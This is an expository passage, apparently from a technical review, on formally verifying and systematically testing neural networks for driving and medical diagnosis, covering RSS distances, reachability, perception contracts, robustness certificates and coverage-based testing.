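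The most serious objection is that the formula treats the gap and both speeds as known, when the car has to perceive them. If the car measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is really 20 m/s, the safe gap it computes is 5.3 m too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately. They propose at least two independent subsystems for detecting every object, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a fatality rate of one per billion hours. This estimate depends mostly on the subsystems failing independently. Two subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were unrelated, but up to once in 100,000 hours if the same glare or fog blinds both.

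### From rules to checked code

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original proposal gave equations for the cars' motion but did not state the rules themselves in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. The paper rewrites the rules in deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission. Under the rewritten rules, a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The paper does not cover general traffic law.

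*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) extends a safety proof for RSS to executable code. It models the cars as a *hybrid system*, which combines discrete decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems, to prove that cars obeying the rules do not collide along the direction of the lane. It then refines the model into a Python program, using only steps that preserve safety, so the proof also applies to the program. When the program runs in a simulator, monitors derived from the model measure how closely the simulated motion matches the model. A mismatch points to a fault in the model's assumptions that the theorem prover could not detect.

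Many traffic rules involve time, which temporal logic can express with operators such as "always" and "until". The school bus rule from the first section could become "always, if the car has stopped for a bus with active signals, its speed stays at zero until the signals end". A tool could check a planner against this rule and would reject one that let the car move off early, as Waymo's did before its recall. But "a bus with active signals" is an input to the planner. If the perception system or, as in Austin, a remote assistant gives the planner a wrong answer, the car could drive past the bus without breaking the formula.

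### A neural network in the loop

Suppose a neural network now chooses the acceleration. Safety depends on where the car ends up, so a proof about the network's outputs alone is not enough. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that the specification for such a system usually concerns the state of the machine, and that the machine's behaviour depends on both the physics and the network.

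*Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of states through the loop. For example, a gap might be between 50 and 51 m and closing at 4 to 5 m/s. A verifier first bounds the network's output over this set and might find that the output always reduces the closing speed by 1 to 2 m/s each second. After a tenth of a second, the gap is then between about 49.5 and 50.6 m and the closing speed between 3.8 and 4.9 m/s. The verifier repeats the calculation from this new set. If no set contains a gap of zero, no starting state in the original range leads to a crash within the time covered. The range of gaps grows from 1 m to 1.1 m in the first step, and part of such growth is an artefact of treating gap and speed as unrelated. After enough steps, the sets can become too loose to prove anything.

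*NNV* (2020) applies this method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed on an open road and a safe distance behind another car. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU units and acts every 0.1 seconds. The analysis covers the 50 decisions it makes in the five seconds after the car in front slows down. The tool could prove safety for only some initial speeds of the front car. The researchers had trained the controller on a linear model of the car, and the same controller was much less safe with a more realistic non-linear model.

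In the RSS example, the rear car needs 5.75 seconds to stop, so a proof that covers only five seconds would end while it was still moving. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit. The method starts with a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted accelerations in each state. In a simple version for cruise control, a car closing at 10 m/s with 4 m/s² of braking needs 12.5 m to stop closing, so a state with a larger gap is recoverable. The envelope permits an acceleration only if the next state will be recoverable too. A theorem prover shows once that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. A neural network verifier then has to check only that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every recoverable state, without following the car through time.

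For cruise control, the method took 47 to 300 seconds either to prove a network safe or to list all the regions where it was unsafe. It scales only to small networks. The largest that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units and was part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which has one network for each previous instruction to the pilot. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two of the eight networks were safe and six were unsafe. A further experiment examined a controller for steering an airship, which had performed very well on average. Trials in typical wind had not revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

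The cruise control proof assumes that the front car drives at a constant speed. Under that assumption, two cars travelling at 20 m/s one metre apart are safe, whereas RSS requires 40.4 m between them. Both proofs are correct, and they differ only in what they allow the front car to do. The 2026 verification competition also had a cruise control benchmark, whose contradictory results were mentioned in the previous section. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark from its proposers. Without a description, nobody can say how the front car may behave in those 34 proofs.

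### Stand-ins for a pedestrian

All these proofs start with positions and speeds that something else has measured. The natural specification for a pedestrian detector would be that if a pedestrian is in view, the network draws a box around them. A machine can check whether the network draws a box, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, as with the dogs in the first section. Verifiers therefore check substitute properties instead of the real requirement. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks from the 2026 competition.

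| Benchmark | What varies | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector (YOLO) | Pixel values | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Pixel values | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor robot camera (MetaRoom) | Camera position or angle | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a car ahead (cGAN) | Distance and four scene settings | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Generated images of a taxiway (LinearizeNN) | Position, heading and two scene settings | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |

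The object detector is the reduced network for images of 52 by 52 pixels from the first section, based on the well-known YOLOv2 network. It proposes 845 boxes per image. The property holds if, after any small change to the pixels, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Proving this in 66 of 72 cases is a strong result for a detector. However, the property covers only objects that the network found in the original image, so it doesn't apply to a child the network overlooked.

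The outcome was the reverse for traffic signs. The three classifiers tested are binary networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1 to save memory and power. The best one labels 96.45% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark has 45 properties, covering nine images with five sizes of pixel change each. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Nine images are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but the results show that a network built for cheap hardware can have high test accuracy without being locally robust.

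Pixel noise is also a poor model of what happens on a road, where the camera moves and the light changes. MetaRoom covers camera movement, but only the indoor shifts of about 0.00001 m described in the previous section. A car at 20 m/s travels that far in half a microsecond, so very little of this work carries over to driving.

The cGAN benchmark comes closer to a real requirement. A generator network receives a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and draws a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the input distance, which is the kind of guarantee an RSS calculation needs. α,β-CROWN proved it for only eight of 21 small input ranges and refuted it for 12. Even the eight proofs assume that the generator draws vehicles accurately for the distance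 it is given. If it draws a car at 30 m that looks like a real car at 25 m, the proof still holds even though the estimate on the road is wrong. The second network was also trained alongside the generator, so it isn't a perception system built for a car.

LinearizeNN places a similar generator in front of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The property to prove is that the steering output stays within a margin of a linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. Engineers can then replace the camera and network with the formula and its margin in a reachability analysis of the whole aircraft, so the rest of the proof doesn't involve pixels. The gap between generated and real images remains.

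### Bounding the camera's errors

Another approach is to accept that perception will make errors and prove that the car tolerates them. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) describes a method that learns from data both a map from images to the system's position and a bound on that map's error. It then designs a controller that is safe for any error within the bound. The controller must also keep the system near the states visited during training, since the bound may fail elsewhere.

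A *perception contract* generalises this idea. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a set of possible measurements for each true state of the system, subject to two conditions. The set must include whatever the real perception module reports in that state, and the system as a whole must remain within its safe states whichever of these measurements the module reports.

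RSS illustrates how such a contract would be used in a proof. Suppose the contract allows the measured gap to be at most 5% too long and the front car's measured speed to be at most 1 m/s too high. A front car measured at 20 m/s might then be moving at 19 m/s, which raises the required gap from 40.4 to 42.8 m. To guarantee a true gap of 42.8 m, the measured gap must be at least 45 m. With this larger margin, the proof of the whole loop doesn't need to refer to pixels.

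Researchers have built contracts for keeping a car in a straight lane, a system with three state variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft that lands by camera, with six variables, and a drone that flies through gates, with 12. Its algorithm adjusts the contract to fit both the data and the safety requirement, and identifies the conditions under which the system can meet that requirement. It can also find conditions, such as a low sun, in which the system may violate the requirement. This helps when setting an operational design domain.

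Only the second condition of a contract can be proved. The first concerns the real camera, network and world, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* states that researchers check it on data. Suppose testers draw 3,000 images at random from the operational design domain and find no violation. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one image in 1,000 violates the contract. At ten images a second, that could still mean a violation every 100 seconds. Violations also tend to come in runs, because consecutive images share the same glare or unusual vehicle, and a two-second run is far more dangerous than 20 scattered errors. A contract for the distance to a car doesn't help if perception misses the car altogether, so bounds on the size of errors have to come with a bound on how often, and for how long, the system fails to detect something.

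### One network from camera to steering

Contracts need a boundary between perception and planning. An *end-to-end* driving model may not have one, because a single network turns camera images directly into a steering command or a planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, concludes that formal verification of such models is much less developed than testing on benchmarks. According to the review, practical systems will probably need a runtime monitor or a similar mechanism around the network. A typical safety result comes from *DriveSafer* (2026), a method that cut catastrophic failures on the NAVSIM benchmark by 48%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on one set of scenes, and about half the failures remained.

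Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) attempted a proof in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained four small steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units each, in the driving simulator CARLA. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban main road. For each road, one network trained only in clear weather, and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car drove at a constant 20 mph.

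The researchers first had to describe bad weather as a set of images. They rendered the same view twice, once clear and once in fog, for example, and blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s·(fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has to handle one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. They had previously tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. Evidently, an image that looks like fog to a person can affect a network very differently from the fog it is meant to represent.

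Next they needed a limit on steering errors. The car had 0.668 m to spare on either side of its lane. They assumed that an error lasts 1.85 seconds, in which time a steady deviation of 0.84 degrees would use up that room. For each road and type of weather, the verifier bounded the steering's average deviation from its clear-weather value over the whole route, allowing any blend at each point. The main road had 133 points, each with its own value of s, and the computation took a few minutes.

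On the highway, the proofs agreed with simulated drives in all six combinations of network and bad weather. On the main road, they agreed in four of six. In the other two, fog and night for the network trained on all conditions, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not certify it. Ghalan and colleagues found that this was because some patterns push the average over the limit if s changes from point to point. Real fog can be patchy, but the simulator applies the same fog everywhere, so no simulated drive could have produced these patterns.

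The network trained only in clear weather on the main road had an average steering error of 0.37 times the limit with low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times the limit at 60% strength. Checking only the full-strength images would have certified it. The simulated car left its lane on every lap, but those laps used full strength, where the criterion predicted no trouble, so the failure at 60% does not explain the lane departures. Ghalan and colleagues call for separate drives at the intermediate strengths.

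The method proves a bound on steering, but it does not prove whether the car will leave its lane. The researchers chose the figure of 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives, then reused it on the main road. Averaging over a route also lets a long error to the left cancel a long error to the right, though either could take the car out of its lane. In one certified case, with low sun and the network trained on all conditions, the simulated car used the entire 0.668 m. The method is most convincing as a way to choose which conditions to test in drives, but it does not yet replace those drives.

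### What testing has to supply

Every number in the following-distance formula must be based on measurement. Engineers can measure the car's own braking on a track, with worn tyres, a full load and a wet surface, and use the worst result as a_min,brake. The response time runs from the moment the front car brakes to the moment the rear car's brakes take hold, so it includes delays from the camera, the networks and the computer. Increasing it from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds increases the safe gap in the example from 40.4 to 46.7 m. Traffic data can show how hard other drivers brake and how often they exceed the assumed limit.

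Perception needs to be tested against an independent record of the scene, such as data from a more precise sensor or human labels. The tests have to cover the lighting, weather and road types of the operational design domain, and record both the size and duration of errors. For a learned controller, the physical model used in the proof needs to be checked against the real car, since changing the model undid much of the safety of the cruise controller in *NNV*.

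Pedestrian detection is the requirement that depends most on testing. None of the proofs above puts an upper limit on how often a detector misses someone half hidden by a parked van or crossing an unlit road in dark clothes. A tester can only collect such cases, run the system on them and count the misses.

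## Which diagnostic requirements can be proved?

Some requirements for a diagnostic network concern only which output it gives for each input. An example of such a *function property* is "The diagnosis stays the same if the scan becomes 5% brighter." The network's weights determine whether this is true, so a verifier can in principle prove it. Sensitivity, specificity and benefit to patients are *population properties*. They also depend on which patients are ill and what their scans look like, so they can't be proved from the weights alone.

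### Why sensitivity is not in the weights

A network's sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from its weights alone, because both also depend on which patients it examines. Suppose a network flags every lung nodule wider than 6 mm and nothing else. At a hospital where 90% of lung cancer patients have such a nodule, its sensitivity is 90%. A screening clinic sees cancers earlier, and if only 60% of its cancer patients have such a nodule, sensitivity falls to 60%. Specificity depends on the share of people without cancer who have nodules of that size. Benefit to patients depends on still more, including whether earlier treatment works better.

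Somebody therefore has to find out who was ill. A biopsy can settle the question, but doctors mainly take biopsies from people with suspicious findings, so biopsies reveal little about cancers that everyone missed. Follow-up finds some of these missed cancers, but it took up to two years in the Swedish mammography trial.

Expert reading is quicker, but the experts' labels can be biased. *Rethinking Generalization* (2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical drug trial for multiple sclerosis, in which software outlines brain lesions on MRI scans and a human rater corrects the outlines. Some patients also have lesions that light up after an injection of contrast agent, which is enough to show that the treatment has failed. A busy rater who sees one might leave the other outlines uncorrected. The reference outlines would then be less accurate for patients with active disease, and a network could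 match those outlines perfectly but still measure the lesions wrongly.

### Risk scores and protected attributes

Function properties are easiest to prove for networks that read a few numbers from a patient's record. X can be the whole range of plausible values, as with the controlled machines in the second section, so the proof covers every patient whose values fall in that range.

*Monotonicity* is a natural requirement for a risk score: the score should never fall when a risk marker rises and everything else stays the same. Take a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, a blood marker m and the patient's age a, both rescaled:

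score = ReLU(m + a) − w·ReLU(m − 0.5)

The first unit is always on, because m + a is never negative. While m is below 0.5, the second unit is off and the score rises at a rate of 1. Above 0.5, the rate is 1 − w. If w is 1, the score levels off but never falls, which proves monotonicity for all patients. If w is 1.2, the score of a patient with a = 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as the marker rises from 0.5 to 1. Testing only patients with marker values below 0.5 would not reveal this fall.

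A verifier can check larger networks by bounding the same rate of change over each part of the input range. Monotonicity is defined by comparing two runs of one network, which the competition's standard file format could not express until a new version was released in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report results for a monotonicity benchmark on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. The benchmark's proposers had not supplied a description, so it is unclear how serious the violations are, but the result suggests that engineers should not expect ordinary training to produce monotonicity.

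Clinicians also have to decide whether the requirement is medically right. Both very low and very high blood potassium are dangerous, so a risk score that never fell as potassium rose would be wrong for some patients.

A verifier can also prove that a network's answer does not change when only a protected attribute, such as sex, changes. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on census records rather than clinical data, using two networks with 24 and 50 hidden units. Their tool certified 89% of cases for the smaller network and 87% for the larger one, in under 0.8 seconds each. If the protected attribute has only two possible values, though, running the network once with each value would show whether the answer changes, without a verifier.

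When the other entries may also vary slightly, proof becomes more useful, because testing cannot cover infinitely many combinations, but it also becomes harder. When those entries could move by up to 0.10, the certified share fell to 22% for the smaller network and 27% for the larger, and the average time rose to 5.5 and 99 seconds, respectively.

A proof of this kind would be weak evidence of fairness between groups of patients. A developer could meet the requirement by deleting the sex entry, but height and blood values would still give the network much the same information. Ignoring sex may also make a diagnosis worse, because normal haemoglobin levels differ between men and women. Equal sensitivity for women and men is a separate requirement, and it is a population property.

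### Outlining a lung

*Segmentation* networks label every pixel, for instance as lung or not lung, and doctors use the outlines to measure organs and tumours. Tumlin and colleagues tested their tool's conformal mode on an object detector, where each of three properties took 111 to 132 seconds. They refer to *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) for experiments on medical images.

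Hashemi and colleagues tested two U-Nets, a common medical network design. One outlines lungs in chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels and has 14.8 million parameters. The other works on retinal scans of 304 by 304 pixels and has 5.5 million parameters. In some experiments they perturbed the whole image, and in others they darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, each by its own amount. They used 200 test images, and a run took an average of 5.6 minutes for the lung network and 9.8 minutes for the retinal one.

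The main difficulty is the number of pixels, which is 262,144 in an X-ray of this size. If each pixel kept its label with a probability of 99.9%, adding up the possible failures would allow for 262 changed pixels, so it would guarantee nothing about the image as a whole. The method avoids this by reducing each altered image to one number, the largest error anywhere in its output.

1. The tool makes 4,000 altered versions of one image, runs the network on them and encloses the outputs in a convex shape, after compressing them to fewer dimensions.
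2. It makes 8,000 more versions, measures how far each output lies from its nearest match in the shape, and widens the shape by the second-largest error.
3. For each pixel, it reads off the range of scores that each label can have. If the lowest score of one label is above the highest score of every other, the pixel's label is fixed.

If more than one altered image in 1,000 fell outside the widened shape, the chance that at most one of the 8,000 would do so would be only about 0.3%. The guarantee is therefore that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of images altered in the same way leave all the certified pixels unchanged at once.

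The guarantee covers one image at a time and, as with any conformal method, only alterations drawn from the distribution the researchers chose. For example, if a tester darkens each of 100 pixels by an independent, uniformly random amount, the chance that all of them fall in the darkest tenth of their ranges is one in 10¹⁰⁰. A badly exposed X-ray darkens them all together, so the test would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs only when all of them are that dark.

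The check also compares the network's output with its own outline of the original image. If the U-Net leaves out a corner of the lung in the original and in every altered version, those pixels count as robust.

In return, conformal methods can leave far fewer pixels undecided than competing methods. On a network that labels street scenes, a simpler conformal method, which encloses the outputs in a box instead of a fitted shape, left fewer than 0.08% of pixels undecided, while two methods based on randomized smoothing left between 5% and 39%. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the guarantees differ, because smoothing covers every image within its radius, but only for the smoothed network.

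Researchers are also trying to get worst-case guarantees for three-dimensional scans. Johnson (2024) describes a project on outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in MRI volumes, and *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) proposes a new way to represent altered volumes for U-Nets. Tumlin and colleagues ran a sound method on clips of four small frames showing handwritten digits and proved seven of ten cases at each radius, in about 36 seconds per case on average. Scaling up to MRI will be difficult because memory and running time grow with every added frame, and an MRI volume can have more than a hundred slices.

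### Recognising a medical question

The annual verification competition includes a small medical problem that uses text rather than images. Chatbots can give harmful medical advice, and one safeguard is a classifier that recognises medical questions before the chatbot answers them. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues built the safeNLP benchmark around such a classifier and a second one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot.

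The medical data set in *NLP Verification* (2024) has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others. A language model turns each query into a list of 30 numbers, called an *embedding*, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. To build a specification, the researchers take a medical query and generate variants with the same meaning by introducing typing errors, changing words or having another language model rephrase it. They find the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The specification requires the classifier to label every point in the box as medical.

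In the 2026 competition, the two leading tools proved or disproved all 1,080 of these properties across the two classifiers, within the limit of 20 seconds per property. Speed is therefore not an obstacle for networks this small. The classifiers failed 61% of the properties, even though their designers had trained them on difficult points from such boxes.

Those failures may be less alarming than they look. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, notes that every point in the space of images is a valid image. But not every point in the embedding space corresponds to a sentence, so a counterexample in the box may not match any question that someone could type. The proofs don't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box. They also leave out the language model that computes the embeddings, although *ANTONIO* describes verifying both parts together as the ideal.

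Each classifier's properties all require the same label, "medical" for one classifier and "asking about a robot" for the other. A classifier that labelled every sentence as medical would pass its half of the benchmark and make the chatbot useless. Only a test on ordinary questions would reveal the problem.

### Pixel noise and scanner changes

Hospitals want to know whether a network will still work on a different scanner, but most robustness proofs don't address this. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that researchers mainly use verification for deliberate attacks and testing for natural corruption such as blur and changes in brightness.

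In MRI, the changes that a proof covers can be very different from those that a scanner produces. MRI images often contain a *bias field*, which *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) describes as a smooth variation in brightness across the image. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a test of brain tumour segmentation, the mildest artificial bias field changes brightness by up to 30%. For a pixel of medium brightness, that is about 38 of the 255 steps. The certified classifiers in the second section had radii of 2 and 8 steps, so a proof of that kind would not cover even the mildest field, although it would cover countless speckled patterns that no scanner produces.

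Widening the radius to 38 steps would cover the bias field, but it would also let each pixel change by up to 15% of the full range independently of its neighbours. That is enough to add or erase a faint lesion, so a network that gave the same answer for every image within that radius would be useless for detecting such lesions.

Defenders of verification reply that X does not have to be a box around the pixels. A change in brightness and contrast can be described with two numbers, one to multiply every pixel by and one to add. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark that treats bias fields the same way, using extra layers in front of an image classifier to turn 16 numbers into a smooth field and apply it to the picture. The verifier searches over 16 numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and X contains only smooth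 fields. The 2026 competition reused problems from this benchmark and three other old ones, rewriting some to be harder, and two tools solved all 120.

That answers the complaint about unrealistic noise well, although the classifier had 363,000 parameters and labelled small photographs, not MRI scans. The brain tumour study tested its network on 271 cases, each in a clean version and eleven corrupted ones, but it used only one random bias field at each of three strengths. A proof would cover every field that the 16 numbers can describe, at every strength up to the limit.

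Neither method shows that a network will work on a new scanner. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* describes its corruptions as a proxy for changes in image acquisition, not a substitute for testing on new groups of patients. A proof over simulated fields has the same limitation, since a new scanner may also bring a different resolution, different image-processing software and different patients. Still, *Testing the Trust* reports that most studies of one family of medical segmentation networks evaluate them mainly on clean images, so checking them against even simulated changes would be an improvement.

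### When stability hides a lesion

A robustness proof can guarantee that a network will miss a lesion, even when it diagnoses the original scan correctly. Suppose a verifier proves that the network classifies as healthy every image that differs from a healthy scan by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel. If a faint lesion brightens some of the pixels by 6 steps, the new image is within that limit, so the network will classify it as healthy too.

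The problem remains under a different measure of distance, the one that randomized smoothing uses. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that brightens each pixel by a tenth of the full range changes the image by a distance of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. The smoothed classifier in the second section had a certified radius of 1.23, so this lesion, which is much more visible, would fall within it.

Averages can also hide failures on small lesions. Hashemi and colleagues score each image by the share of its pixels that are robust. A lesion of 100 pixels makes up 0.04% of one of their X-rays, so a network could miss the whole lesion after a slight change to the image and still score 99.96%.

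If radiologists specify the faintest lesion that matters, engineers can choose a perturbation radius too small to add or remove it. It is better still to allow only changes that a few numbers can describe, such as brightening the whole scan, which cannot add a lesion, or applying a bias field smooth enough that it cannot create a small spot. The correct diagnosis is the same for every scan these changes can produce. If the network gives two different answers within that set, at least one is wrong, so the verifier can find a mistake without anyone knowing whether the patient is ill.

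Proofs can also start from scans whose diagnosis is known. Suppose a hospital has scans from 200 patients with confirmed cancer. The network flags 180 of them, and a verifier proves for 150 of those that the network would flag them at any brightness within 10% of the original. Sensitivity on these patients is then 90% for the original scans and at least 75% at any brightness in that range. A network that called everyone healthy would score zero on both measures. The 75% minimum is proved for these 200 patients, but for anyone else it is an estimate, with the same sampling error as any test on 200 cases.

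## How are neural networks tested systematically before use?

The 200 scans in the last example were useful because somebody had already confirmed that the patients had cancer. Testers call a source of right answers an *oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*. Running a network on a million scans is easy, but a radiologist labeling them at one minute per scan would need about eight working years. In driving, there may be no single right answer, since several steering angles can be equally safe.

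### Tests without an answer key

*Differential testing* runs several systems built for the same job on the same input. If one network labels an image a car and two others label it a face, at least one of them is wrong, and testers can tell this without a person having to label the image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore*. In one of their examples, a steering network correctly turned left, but when they darkened the image, it turned right, into the guardrail.

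Networks trained on similar data may share a mistake, which a test that looks for disagreements between them will miss. Very similar networks also rarely disagree, which makes disagreements hard to find. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by one image, the search for a disagreement timed out.

*Metamorphic testing* needs only one network. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then checks whether the output follows. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, describe a tool called DeepTest that adds fog or rain to road photographs. Fog doesn't bend the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same. DeepTest accepts the angle on an altered image if

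(human driver's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ · MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a tolerance that the tester picks. One recorded drive therefore supplies the answers for any number of foggy versions. Suppose the errors on clear images are typically 3 degrees, so that MSE is 9, and λ is 4. The network may then be up to 6 degrees off in fog. A larger λ lets real errors through, and a smaller one flags harmless differences. The rule is also lenient towards bad networks, because one that is typically 6 degrees off in clear weather may be 12 degrees off in fog.

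In medicine, whether a change to an image is harmless depends on the anatomy. A mirrored photograph of a left retina looks like a right retina, so a network that grades diabetic eye disease should give both the same grade. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare but real condition that a network would be right to report. Rescaling an X-ray doesn't affect whether the heart looks enlarged, because radiologists compare its width with the width of the chest. But they measure lung nodules in millimetres, so a rescaled nodule is a different finding unless the software also receives the new pixel size.

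Programs that automatically alter test images can make the original label wrong. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes an experiment in which this happened frequently. A network that appears to fail on such an image may have given the correct answer. And as with robustness proofs, a network passes if it misses a tumour in both the original image and the altered one.

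### Counting neurons

Testers also want to know whether their tests are varied enough. For conventional software, they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Some safety standards require this. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because the network runs the same multiplications on every input. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of the 15 networks that Pei, Cao and colleagues examined.

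They proposed *neuron coverage* instead. A unit counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the number of covered units divided by the number of all units. A small network from the survey by Huang and colleagues shows how to compute it. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers of three ReLU units each:

a₁ = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(−2x₂), a₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

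b₁ = ReLU(2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃), b₂ = ReLU(3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃), b₃ = ReLU(−a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃)

With t = 0 and only these six units counted, the input (0, 1) gives a₁ = 1, a₃ = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₃ = 8. The other two units stay at zero, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. The input (1, 0) switches on a₁, b₁ and b₂. Together the two tests cover five units, or 83%, and no further test can raise that, because a₂ is zero for every permitted input.

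So two tests reach the maximum, but they cover only two of the four on-off patterns that the six units go through as the inputs vary. The other two patterns fill 44% of the input square, and the tests would miss a fault there. Huang notes in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that full neuron coverage is too easy to reach, while covering every on-off pattern would amount to formal verification.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei, Cao and colleagues built, combines coverage with differential testing. It starts from an image on which all the networks agree and changes it step by step to increase

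DeepXplore tests several neural networks trained for the same task by searching for inputs on which they disagree. It starts with an input that all the networks label the same way, then changes it gradually to maximize (the other networks' confidence in the original label) − λ₁ · (one network's confidence in it) + λ₂ · (the output of a unit not yet covered). The first two terms push one network to disagree with the rest, and the third activates a unit that earlier tests did not. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these goals.

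The first two terms push the networks toward different outputs, and the third raises coverage. Starting from 2,000 road images, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three steering networks. The share of units its inputs covered was also about 34 percentage points higher than with the same number of randomly chosen test inputs.

Most of the disagreements would probably have been found without the coverage term. In three trials on digit classifiers, adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei, Cao and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the altered images differed more from their originals, which they interpret as greater diversity. But images can all differ greatly from their originals and still reveal the same fault.

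### Does coverage find faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that test sets with higher neuron coverage are better at exposing failures. They used eight networks, two of them for steering, and two standard attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a network fail. They added a term to each attack that pushes coverage up, and produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Measuring coverage at four thresholds gave them 64 correlations between coverage and the success of the attacks. Two were strong and positive, both on the same digit classifier, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

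This is good evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests. It's weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of an existing test set, because optimizing the same image for both the attack and the added term makes the attack less effective. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but do not call the measure useless.

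Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, addressed the practical question more directly by using natural images. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. Across four data sets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and faults.

A measure called geometric diversity did better, and it doesn't need access to the network under test. A separate, pretrained network turns each image into a vector of features, and the measure is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, it equals sin²θ, which is 0 for identical images and 1 for images that share no features. The separate network was trained on everyday photographs, so hospitals would need to check that its features also distinguish types of tumour before relying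 on them.

Another weakness of neuron coverage is that it depends on the threshold. In the data of Harel-Canada and colleagues, the original test images covered 95% of the neurons in a 56-layer image classifier at a threshold of 0, but 1.3% at 0.75. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that applies at any threshold. High coverage means that the tests exercise the features the network learned in training, which may only show that the test set shares the training set's biases. If a pedestrian detector never learned to recognise wheelchairs, it has no wheelchair neuron that could show up as uncovered and alert the tester.

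Researchers have developed better measures, such as *surprise coverage*, which shows whether the tests span the whole range from familiar to surprising inputs by comparing the network's internal response to each test input with its responses to the training data. Guo and colleagues report two comparisons in which surprise coverage tracked errors better than neuron coverage. It was less sensitive to whether the tests included many classes of object. In a third study, the links between several coverage measures and errors changed with the data set and the number of tests.

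A 2023 measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC, drops the threshold and uses the spread of the units' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can then lower coverage. If two tests give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

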